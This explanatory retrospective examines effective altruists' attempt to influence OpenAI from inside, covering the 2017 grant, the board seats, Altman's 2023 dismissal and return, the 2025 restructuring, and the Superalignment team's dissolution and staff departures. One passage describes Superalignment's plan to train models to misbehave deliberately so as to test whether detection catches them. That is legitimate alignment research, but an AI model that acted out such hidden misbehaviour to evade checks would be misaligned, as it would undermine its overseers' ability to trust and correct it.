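# Did the effective altruist attempt to influence OpenAI from inside fail? The 2024 retrospectives

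## What the inside strategy was and why people expected it to work

From 2017 onwards, funders and researchers in the effective altruism movement tried to make OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, safer from within. They gave it money, sat on its board and encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs there. Forum writers often call this inside strategy the "inside game". The alternative was outside pressure through criticism, the press, the courts or regulators, or by refusing to work there. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the movement's debate, then argued over whether the strategy had failed.

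### The lab and the funder

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Donors committed $1 billion, although the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years. The founders also wanted to spread AI as widely as possible, which was the first thing that people who feared the technology objected to.

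Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many started with global poverty, and AI risk later became one of the movement's leading causes. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was funded by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*, Moskovitz was worth about $14.3 billion at the end of 2017, and the couple intended to give away nearly all of it. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, said in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)* that it was giving a bit over $100 million a year to causes including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and AI risk. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI, $30 million over three years, was therefore nearly a tenth of its annual giving.

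### What the nonprofit board could do

A seat on OpenAI's board mattered more after March 2019, when the lab set up a "capped-profit" company to raise the billions of dollars it wanted for computing power. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) said the company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, even at the expense of investors' stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The operating agreement, which the campaigners at Not For Private Gain have quoted, ranks the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

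The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without permission from investors or anyone else, as they did with Altman in November 2023 (Confino 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the nonprofit board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The structure lasted until October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation under the renamed OpenAI Foundation (OpenAI, *Built to benefit everyone*).

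### The argument for going inside

Supporters of the strategy assumed that somebody would build very powerful AI whether or not the people who feared it took part. If so, it mattered who built it first and how careful they were.

The strategy also assumed that only a few organisations had a chance of building transformative AI. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) looked for groups outside academia and government that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It found two, OpenAI and DeepMind, and possibly a third, Vicarious. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any organisation working only on reducing risk.

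Open Philanthropy also argued that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away. It therefore preferred a close relationship with OpenAI over a bet on one line of research, because the relationship would let it react to whatever happened. It expected the partnership to do more good than the money, and it called OpenAI's leadership "highly value-aligned" with its own views. OpenAI's staff reviewed this text before publication, so it is unlikely to contain blunt doubts about OpenAI.

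The last step in the argument was that hostility toward the labs could backfire. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blogs many people in the movement read, made this case in August 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the leading labs had safety teams, funded them well and gave them access to the newest models. A campaign against the labs might end all that, and it might turn AI researchers in general against safety work, much as oil workers resent environmentalists. Shaming would also have the most effect on the most conscientious companies. Alexander asked whether his readers would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044, using dates he said he had made up. He was writing five years after the grant, when the movement already had something to lose, and his argument supports staying inside better than it supports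 having gone in.

The argument is weak where it moves from "somebody will build it" to "we should help a careful group to build it". Even if advanced AI is inevitable, it could arrive sooner, and in a greater rush, because safety-minded people gave one lab money, labour and credibility.

Jade Leung, an AI governance researcher, made the more general case for relying on companies in a 2018 talk to an EA audience, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (transcript published 2019). She argued that governments move too slowly and know too little about the technology to lead at the start, while private labs have the expertise, see developments as they happen and already operate across borders. She added that labs have selfish reasons to behave well, because clumsy regulation is expensive for them and public anger drives away customers and employees. Her example was DNA synthesis companies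 in the United States, which began screening orders for malicious uses a couple of years before screening became government policy.

Much of Leung's argument depended on companies acting well when public pressure was strong enough to affect their profits, and she granted that such pressure sometimes fails. Questioners asked what would happen if the labs' sense of right and wrong differed from the public's. She answered that only a handful of labs really mattered, so people could lobby their founders individually, and that some founders had spoken about the issues in consistent and encouraging ways. She said she had not solved the problem of what recourse anyone would have if the labs went wrong, and invited suggestions. She was also sceptical that technical researchers could do much to change their employer's strategy, which weakened the case for trying to influence OpenAI by working there.

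### Three channels of influence

Money and board seats were the most direct way to influence OpenAI. Karnofsky joined the board as part of the grant, and he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said he planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. The seat would give the funder early knowledge of what the lab was doing and a voice in decisions. Under the 2019 structure, the seat also carried a vote on who ran the company.

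The second channel was OpenAI's safety staff. Its alignment researchers could use the company's computers to study the newest systems, and they would work near the colleagues who built those systems and could apply the results. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety work at a leading lab would make the subject respectable and give researchers a career in it. Two OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, so the funder had personal ties to the safety staff from the beginning. By 2019 OpenAI had around 100 people, and safety was one of its three main areas, alongside policy and capabilities research (making AI more powerful).

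Recruitment was meant to spread influence more widely through the company. Career advisers in the movement, above all 80,000 Hours, pointed people towards jobs at OpenAI. They hoped that enough employees who took the risks seriously would change the company's norms, and that some would rise to decision-making positions. One reader of an April 2017 blog post thought this had already happened, and that safety-inclined staff, and now Karnofsky on the board, had reduced the openness in OpenAI's name to a background value. The danger was that a recruit might do more to increase the company's capabilities than to make it cautious.

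### Objections from the time

Alexander first objected six days after OpenAI's launch, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother and so wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the testing. Openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but if it improves suddenly and is hard to control, openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Alexander suspected that competition was already so intense that OpenAI's founders were acting out of desperation.

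Open Philanthropy listed the essay among the sources for its grant page. It agreed that wide distribution might be dangerous, and it thought OpenAI's more recent statements had moved towards the same view. By 2017, then, Open Philanthropy had a reasonable answer to the complaint about openness but a weaker one to the worry about racing.

The writer Ben Hoffman took up that worry in April 2017. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to take time to check its work, until it faced a credible rival. Commenters replied that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu had serious research groups too, and that DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had done far more to alarm governments in Asia. Hoffman allowed that DeepMind might matter less than he had thought. He also considered it more likely that neither lab was working on anything highly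 relevant to superintelligence, and that the harm was in diverting money and attention from people who were. AI progress since then suggests that the labs' work was relevant, which makes his warning about a race more important than his warning about diverted resources.

Hoffman also objected that the grant served as an endorsement. Some people had called the board seat cheap, since $30 million was only 3% of what donors had pledged to OpenAI. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's approval. In the discussion below the post, he worried that people deciding a year later where to put their efforts would see the grant and take it for a consensus. Readers offered more innocent explanations, for instance that OpenAI might not yet have received the pledged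 money, or that the grant might have been a trial that both sides could extend.

Hoffman made the broadest criticism in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He wrote that buying a say over an organisation implies having better judgment than the people who run it, and that Open Philanthropy had no record of results to support that claim. He also found it worrying that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister, both of which Open Philanthropy had disclosed. But he saw narrow reasons to expect a small improvement at OpenAI, and conceded that insiders might know things they could not easily explain to outsiders.

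Critics had publicly raised the objections about racing and endorsement within weeks of the grant. They paid less attention to enforcement, meaning what directors could do if the chief executive, the staff and the investors all opposed them. Leung's unanswered question about recourse came closest to addressing this.

### From the launch to the resignations

OpenAI launched in December 2015. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, and announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019. In 2021 former OpenAI researchers founded a rival lab, Anthropic, and Karnofsky left the board. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set up the Superalignment team in July 2023. On 17 November 2023 the board announced Altman's dismissal, saying he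 had not been consistently candid with it (OpenAI, 2023). He returned within days. In mid-May 2024 the Superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*.

### What "failed" could mean

Saying that the strategy failed can mean that it gave its backers no leverage, did more harm than good, or was a bad idea from the start. The retrospectives often conflate these claims, though one can be true without the others. Each also depends on what would have happened without the grant, the board seat or the hire.

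Leverage is the ability to make OpenAI do something that its leadership would not otherwise have done. Safety work at OpenAI does not prove leverage, because leaders who shared the funder's concerns might have started that work anyway. In an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky gave a modest account of Karnofsky's role, saying he kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The participant also warned that counterfactual influence on a board is hard to establish. Minutes might record what a director argued for, but not what the others would have decided without that director.

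Even if the strategy gave real leverage, it could still have done more harm than good. Judging that means comparing what happened with a world in which OpenAI had less money, a weaker reputation for safety and different employees. The participant who had talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant OpenAI would almost certainly still have got started, and would most likely have raised its next round sooner. Another participant replied with a simple model in which each $1 million spent on research has an independent 1% chance of producing a result that attracts investors. For a lab with no other funds, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). For a lab that already has $300 million to spend, another $30 million adds only about 1.3 percentage points. The harm done by the grant therefore depends on how much of the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI could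 have called on. A participant who had sat on Vicarious's board rejected the model because investors there had paid for a good story and smaller milestones.

Whether the strategy was reasonable depends on what people could know when they chose it, not on how it turned out. Open Philanthropy said that it would "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact", and a bet of that kind usually fails even when it is worth making. The strategy should therefore be compared with the best alternative use of the funder's money and Karnofsky's time in 2017. According to Hoffman, the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four organisations devoted to AI risk combined. A funder could excuse almost any failure by pointing to long odds, but Open Philanthropy had also planned in advance to review the partnership each year and ask whether it had led to concrete differences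 in what OpenAI did.

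## The $30 million grant and the board seats

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal of $10 million a year for three years in general support and a seat on the nonprofit board for Holden Karnofsky. It justified the grant less by what the money would do than by the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. After three years, it would consider renewing the grant and ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly moving OpenAI in that direction.

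Altman does not seem to have needed the deal. One participant in the EA Forum thread on the board seat described Altman's offer as a friendly invitation, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. If so, Open Philanthropy had little to bargain with once it had the seat.

Open Philanthropy had disclosed the personal ties that worried Ben Hoffman in 2017. Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with Dario and Christiano. Four years later, Karnofsky left the board because of his tie to the Amodeis.

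### Who held the seats

Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped start Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then her husband, gave up his board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some forum commenters understood that she was Karnofsky's replacement, but Open Philanthropy had no right to appoint her. Its claim to a seat had lapsed after the first three years, according to a commenter who checked with the funder.

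Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since 2018. She and Toner both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with close links to effective altruism. When people later talked about the movement's seats, they meant directors like these, who shared its worries but did not answer to it and could not be replaced by it. The $30 million itself bought one seat for about four years. It is still unclear how much Karnofsky influenced the choice of Toner, and therefore how much credit or blame the grant deserves for what happened in 2023.

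By one commenter's count, directors who worried about AI risk had a majority, or nearly one, at several points after 2018. That count is uncertain because it depends on how one classifies Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman and two other directors left in 2023. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

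### Why the dismissal failed

The best evidence about November 2023 comes from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI towards profit without his knowledge. The witnesses testified under oath, though several had their own conduct to defend. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that after a three-week trial in 2026, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

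McCauley's testimony is the most direct evidence of what a board seat was worth. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her concern that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual structure to work. He had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT. After Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy, he also lied to another director, claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Open Philanthropy had expected a seat to bring early knowledge of what the lab was doing, but by late 2022 the directors were not getting even that.

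Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had kept it from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not thought to check her stories with the other people involved. He said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

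On 16 November the four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They had prepared very little. Lopatto (2026), who followed Toner's testimony, noted that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or taken input from Microsoft or any other investor. Secrecy was reasonable if they expected Altman to outmanoeuvre them, but it left them with no allies ready when he fought back.

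They had counted on Murati. According to Toner, Murati would not stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had helped cause it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati spent that Sunday night exchanging messages with Altman about his return. Her name was first on a letter in which, by Field's figure, more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire all of them to work under Altman. OpenAI then employed about 770 people, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In the same account, Murati says OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back.

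Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He recalled a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these qualified, and by Monday he had signed the employees' letter. At the trial he criticised his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and taking poor legal advice, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

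The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei in charge, which Toner called an option worth considering. Sutskever remembered her as its strongest supporter, though the Marketing AI Institute noted that she has publicly rejected parts of his account. The talks ended within days over practical obstacles. In the deposition, a defence lawyer questioned Sutskever about the chain of connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, to the Amodeis. The ties that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 made it easy to present the directors as friends of a competitor.

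The board's poor execution was partly to blame. If it had explained itself to the staff and secured Murati's public support beforehand, it might have kept more of them. But Nadella's offer would have been a problem for any board. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they couldn't stop him from rebuilding OpenAI inside Microsoft with the same people and no nonprofit above him. Microsoft also had more say over who sat on the nonprofit board than Open Philanthropy did, despite having no seat on it. Nadella also testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for the period after Altman's return and had vetoed at least two, which he described as making suggestions.

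Altman returned after five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, none of whom had a significant connection to effective altruism.

### Fowler's case against the grant

In May 2024, as OpenAI's safety leaders were leaving, Stephen Fowler posted a short argument on LessWrong about the people behind the grant. His first premise was that OpenAI was clearly failing to put safety ahead of capabilities research. The second was that this was the default outcome, because companies and individuals rarely turn down enormous profit and power, so people should distrust altruistic promises that are lucrative to break and hard to enforce. The third was that people who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no personal stake in them. He concluded that those who had recommended the grant,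 among whom he named Karnofsky and Christiano, should have no further part in decisions about AI safety, and that outsiders might need to re-examine every major decision they had influenced.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy had made the grant for the partnership, not to speed OpenAI up. Fowler answered that he had other complaints: the board had failed to remove Altman, the grant had helped OpenAI look safe, and the relationship had encouraged people to work there. He thought the same money could have funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to AI risk, for about a decade at its 2017 budget. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had called general support for OpenAI "likely beneficial on its own", so it had at least been content to see the lab grow.

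Shlegeris then asked Fowler to clarify his claim. Fowler agreed that he meant the grant was obviously bad given what people could know when they made it, so obviously that everyone involved should lose credibility. Shlegeris thought this needed far more support. He noted that when the board dismissed Altman, bettors on prediction markets thought it plausible that Altman would stay out. Shlegeris doubted that Fowler would have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming if that had happened. Fowler moved slightly towards this view, but objected that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI far better than the average bettor did.

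Shlegeris was right about the word "obviously". If informed people could not tell in November 2023 whether the board would win, nobody could have been sure in 2017 that it would lose. But his argument doesn't establish that the grant was a good bet. Traders in the markets were predicting whether Altman would return, and a board that had kept him out might have been left in charge of an almost empty company while he carried on at Microsoft.

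Fowler's second premise has held up better than his conclusion. One commenter suggested testing it by asking whether anyone had said so at the time. Critics had warned in 2017 about racing and endorsement, though less about enforcement. Another commenter called the third premise scapegoating, and argued that an inquiry needs the cooperation of the people who made the mistake, as in aviation and medicine, where investigators look for causes without assigning blame. The commenter added that dismissing leaders after each error would leave a difficult field to beginners. Someone else replied that blameless inquiries suit an organisation whose head can order one and act on its findings, and asked to whom Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable, a question nobody in the exchange answered well.

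### Was the mistake losing the seats?

Another reader still did not think it was a terrible decision to pay $30 million for a board seat at what became the leading AI company, with a structure that might have given a nonprofit real control. In this reader's view, losing the seats destroyed the value of the purchase. At the start of 2023, about half the board belonged to what the reader called the AI safety side, and a year later none of it did. The reader was surprised that people who cared about safety had put so little effort into keeping what may have been their most important asset.

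Open Philanthropy let its formal claim to a board seat lapse in 2020, just as OpenAI was becoming important, and Karnofsky's conflict of interest was foreseeable from the day Anthropic began. A more careful funder might have asked for a permanent right to nominate a director, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have agreed. In an EA Forum discussion soon after Altman's dismissal, one commenter argued that the safety-minded directors had only ever held power that Altman gave them. The commenter said he had invited Open Philanthropy in, voted for the other directors and overseen the design of a structure in which they could dismiss him, then changed his mind once OpenAI turned out to be worth a fortune. If so, the directors could not have done much.

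A reply suggested that, while relations were good, effective altruists could have asked why Altman was handing over power, hired advisers who understood corporate politics, and publicly made their support conditional on directors and employees being free to criticise OpenAI. The last idea might have mattered most, since OpenAI later bound departing staff with non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. These steps would have been easiest before 2021, when Altman still wanted the movement's approval.

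### What the money changed

Fowler also worried that the grant had brought powerful AI closer. The anonymous EA Forum participant who had talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively 0%. That is easy to accept, since OpenAI had already been running for more than a year when the money came, but the grant may still have sped up OpenAI's work.

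The grant was small compared with what donors had pledged, but large compared with OpenAI's spending. Fowler quoted cloud computing costs of $7.9 million in 2017, about a quarter of the lab's expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. This gives some support to the thread's model of research money as repeated chances at a breakthrough, since whether researchers retry a disappointing experiment or give up may depend on how much money they have left. A sceptic in the thread answered that OpenAI could have kept going by calling on its other donors or raising a modest sum at a lower valuation.

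The participant who had talked to Karnofsky thought the grant had probably delayed the creation of the for-profit company and the next funding round. If so, it kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for longer, and some of the acceleration that critics blame on the grant would have happened anyway with investors' money. The grant probably had only a small direct effect on OpenAI's speed, but nobody has measured it.

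### How much one failure should count

People who had thought the board was powerful had to decide how far to change their minds. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that before November 2023 someone gave a 50% chance to the view that the seats carried real power, so that an attempt to dismiss Altman would succeed 40% of the time, and a 50% chance to the view that they carried almost none, so that it would succeed 5% of the time. The attempt fails. Failure had a 60% chance on the first view and 95% on the second, so by Bayes' rule the probability of real power becomes

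0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

A drop from 50% to 39% is modest, because even a fairly powerful board would usually have lost. Success would have changed this person's estimate much more, raising it to about 89%. But someone who thought a powerful board would win 90% of the time should have lowered their estimate from 50% to about 10%. The size of the change depends on how much someone had expected of the board, and anyone who took OpenAI's published structure at face value had expected a lot.

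Scott Alexander argued in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that people should not change their views much after a single event, however big. One of his examples was effective altruism. After FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in 2022, people told effective altruists to call out deceptive chief executives early and to insist on strong boards. After the OpenAI affair, people told them that strong boards are dangerous and that one should never accuse a chief executive without conclusive evidence. Someone who fully accepts each lesson in turn will go back and forth forever. One EA Forum reader objected that Alexander had caricatured the movement's critics.

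His advice is sound when applied only to the fact that Altman returned. But the testimony also shows that the directors heard about ChatGPT late, that nearly all the staff were ready to follow Altman, and that an investor could offer every one of them a job. These details should lower one's estimate of the board's power further than the failure alone does.

In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (The Economist, May 2024), Toner and McCauley said they had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's self-governance could be a model for others. After their experience there, they no longer believed that self-governance could reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called on governments to build effective regulation. They had an interest in blaming the structure rather than their own handling of the dismissal, but they had given up on the approach that their presence on the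 board was supposed to vindicate.

### The restructuring of 2025

The nonprofit's control came under threat again in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed reducing the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that made charitable grants. This time the resistance came from outside. Campaigners objected publicly, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce charities' legal duties in their states, refused to accept the plan. The version OpenAI completed in October 2025 lets the nonprofit appoint and remove the new company's directors, and puts the mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general get regular meetings and advance notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

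Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer whose group campaigned against the original plan, judged the result much better than that plan but a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI had promised in 2015. The public lost the promise that the nonprofit alone would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work. Microsoft may now use OpenAI's technology commercially until 2032, even if AGI arrives sooner. Musk's lawsuit also sought to undo the conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, but it did not change this.

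The attorneys general obtained written commitments that they can enforce in court, which the safety-minded directors never had. They could do so because neither Altman's popularity with his staff nor Microsoft's job offers affected their authority. That is good evidence that outside legal power can succeed where a board's power failed. It is weaker evidence that the movement should have spent its $30 million on outside pressure in 2017, when OpenAI was a small charity doing nothing an attorney general would have tried to stop. The officials also had an easier task, since they had to block a transaction that needed their consent, while the directors were trying to replace a popular chief executive. The officials could also only defend a nonprofit structure that already existed, and Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI wrote nonprofit control into its for-profit company in 2019, although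 nobody has shown that it would have done otherwise without him.

The new safeguards also work only if directors are willing to use them. In November 2025 the committee that can halt a release had four part-time members, including D'Angelo, and no permanent staff. Whitmer doubted they would have the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars.

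## The Superalignment team and the departure of safety staff

A board seat gave the movement a vote only on questions that reached the board. Safety researchers were supposed to have a more everyday influence through their work. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of computing power for that work, but ten months later it dissolved the Superalignment team, which was at the centre of the promise.

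### A promise of computing power

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*, which said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and that the company had no way of controlling it. Existing training methods rely on people judging a model's output, which they cannot do reliably when the work is far beyond them. OpenAI therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and use vast computing power to scale up its work. The team would use AI to help people check other AI, study how models behave on tasks that people cannot check, and train some models to misbehave on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

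All this needed a lot of computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It did not promise all of that to the new team, since it expected other teams to contribute. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He had run OpenAI's previous alignment team and said most of its members had joined the new one.

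One EA Forum commenter took the pledge as a sign that the 2017 grant had paid off. Another replied that the figure was less impressive than it sounded, because OpenAI had promised a share of what it had in 2023, not of what it would have later. Suppose OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 was C, and it set aside 0.2C permanently. If capacity grew 4.2-fold each year, the share after t years would be

0.2C / (4.2ᵗ × C) = 0.2 / 4.2ᵗ.

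The share would fall to 4.8% after one year, 1.1% after two, 0.27% after three and about 0.06% after four, by which time total capacity would have grown about 311-fold.

The commenter's figure of 4.2 is an estimate of how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. OpenAI's total capacity, which also serves customers, may have grown at a different rate. If it only doubled each year, the share after four years would be 1.25%. "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. On any of these readings, OpenAI had promised much less than a fifth of its future compute.

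### What the team received

OpenAI did not deliver even that, according to six people familiar with the team's work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). The team got a much smaller allocation from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions.

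One of the six said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. The company could have made this defence, but it did not respond to Kahn. The pledge was too vague for the team to enforce.

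Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had struggled from the beginning. Both accounts may be right. A LessWrong commenter recalled reports that OpenAI had been very short of compute throughout 2023, so a promise that everyone liked in July could have become hard to keep within months. Sutskever stopped working with the team after the attempt. He was the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute, so the team may have had leverage only while he was in favour.

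### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leike at first said only that he had resigned, then explained why three days later in a series of posts.

Leike had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and they had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, and said it was neglecting subjects including security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and effects on society. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes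 struggled for compute, he wrote, and over the years safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He asked the remaining employees to change the company's culture. He did not name Altman, mention the 20% or describe any particular decision.

Sutskever's farewell is much weaker evidence about OpenAI than Leike's complaints. Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman, and Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after that. He also had reason to be polite. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, later wrote that he and the company had promised not to criticise each other.

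OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other groups. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment, but he too had left by late August. Altman first responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then posted a longer statement saying that OpenAI had raised awareness of AI's risks, released GPT-4 safely and adopted a framework for assessing dangerous models. They said they favoured close testing of models under development and were willing to delay releases until models met their safety bar, but they did not answer the complaint about compute.

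There was a respectable argument for breaking up the team, since researchers who work with the people building a model may find it easier to change the model than a separate team would. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that OpenAI had folded the researchers into its main research arm, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put enough weight on safety. The former team members also no longer had a leader whose main job was to argue for them.

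### How many people left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. That August, he told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish about AI's risks.

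Kokotajlo was also disappointed with what OpenAI did outside the lab. He said the plan in 2022 had been to test models for long-term dangers, persuade companies to commit to how they would respond, and use the results as a template for laws. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

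Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, published a long retrospective within days of Leike's posts. He counted seven safety researchers who had left in six months, several of them senior. He wrote that the fight over Altman could have explained Sutskever's and Leike's exits on their own, but together with the missing compute and the agreements that silenced former staff, they looked like a pattern. He rejected the explanation that OpenAI could not afford basic safety research, since investors were eager to give it money. He thought a clash of cultures or a political struggle fitted the facts better.

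His count included two people whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for allegedly leaking information, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Their dismissals may support his story of a political struggle, but they are not cases of researchers giving up on the company. He also didn't compare the safety staff with anyone else. He had asked three chatbots to list the people who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI, and found that over 70% of those named had left. When a reader asked one of the chatbots the same question about AI capabilities, about 60% of the people it named had left too.

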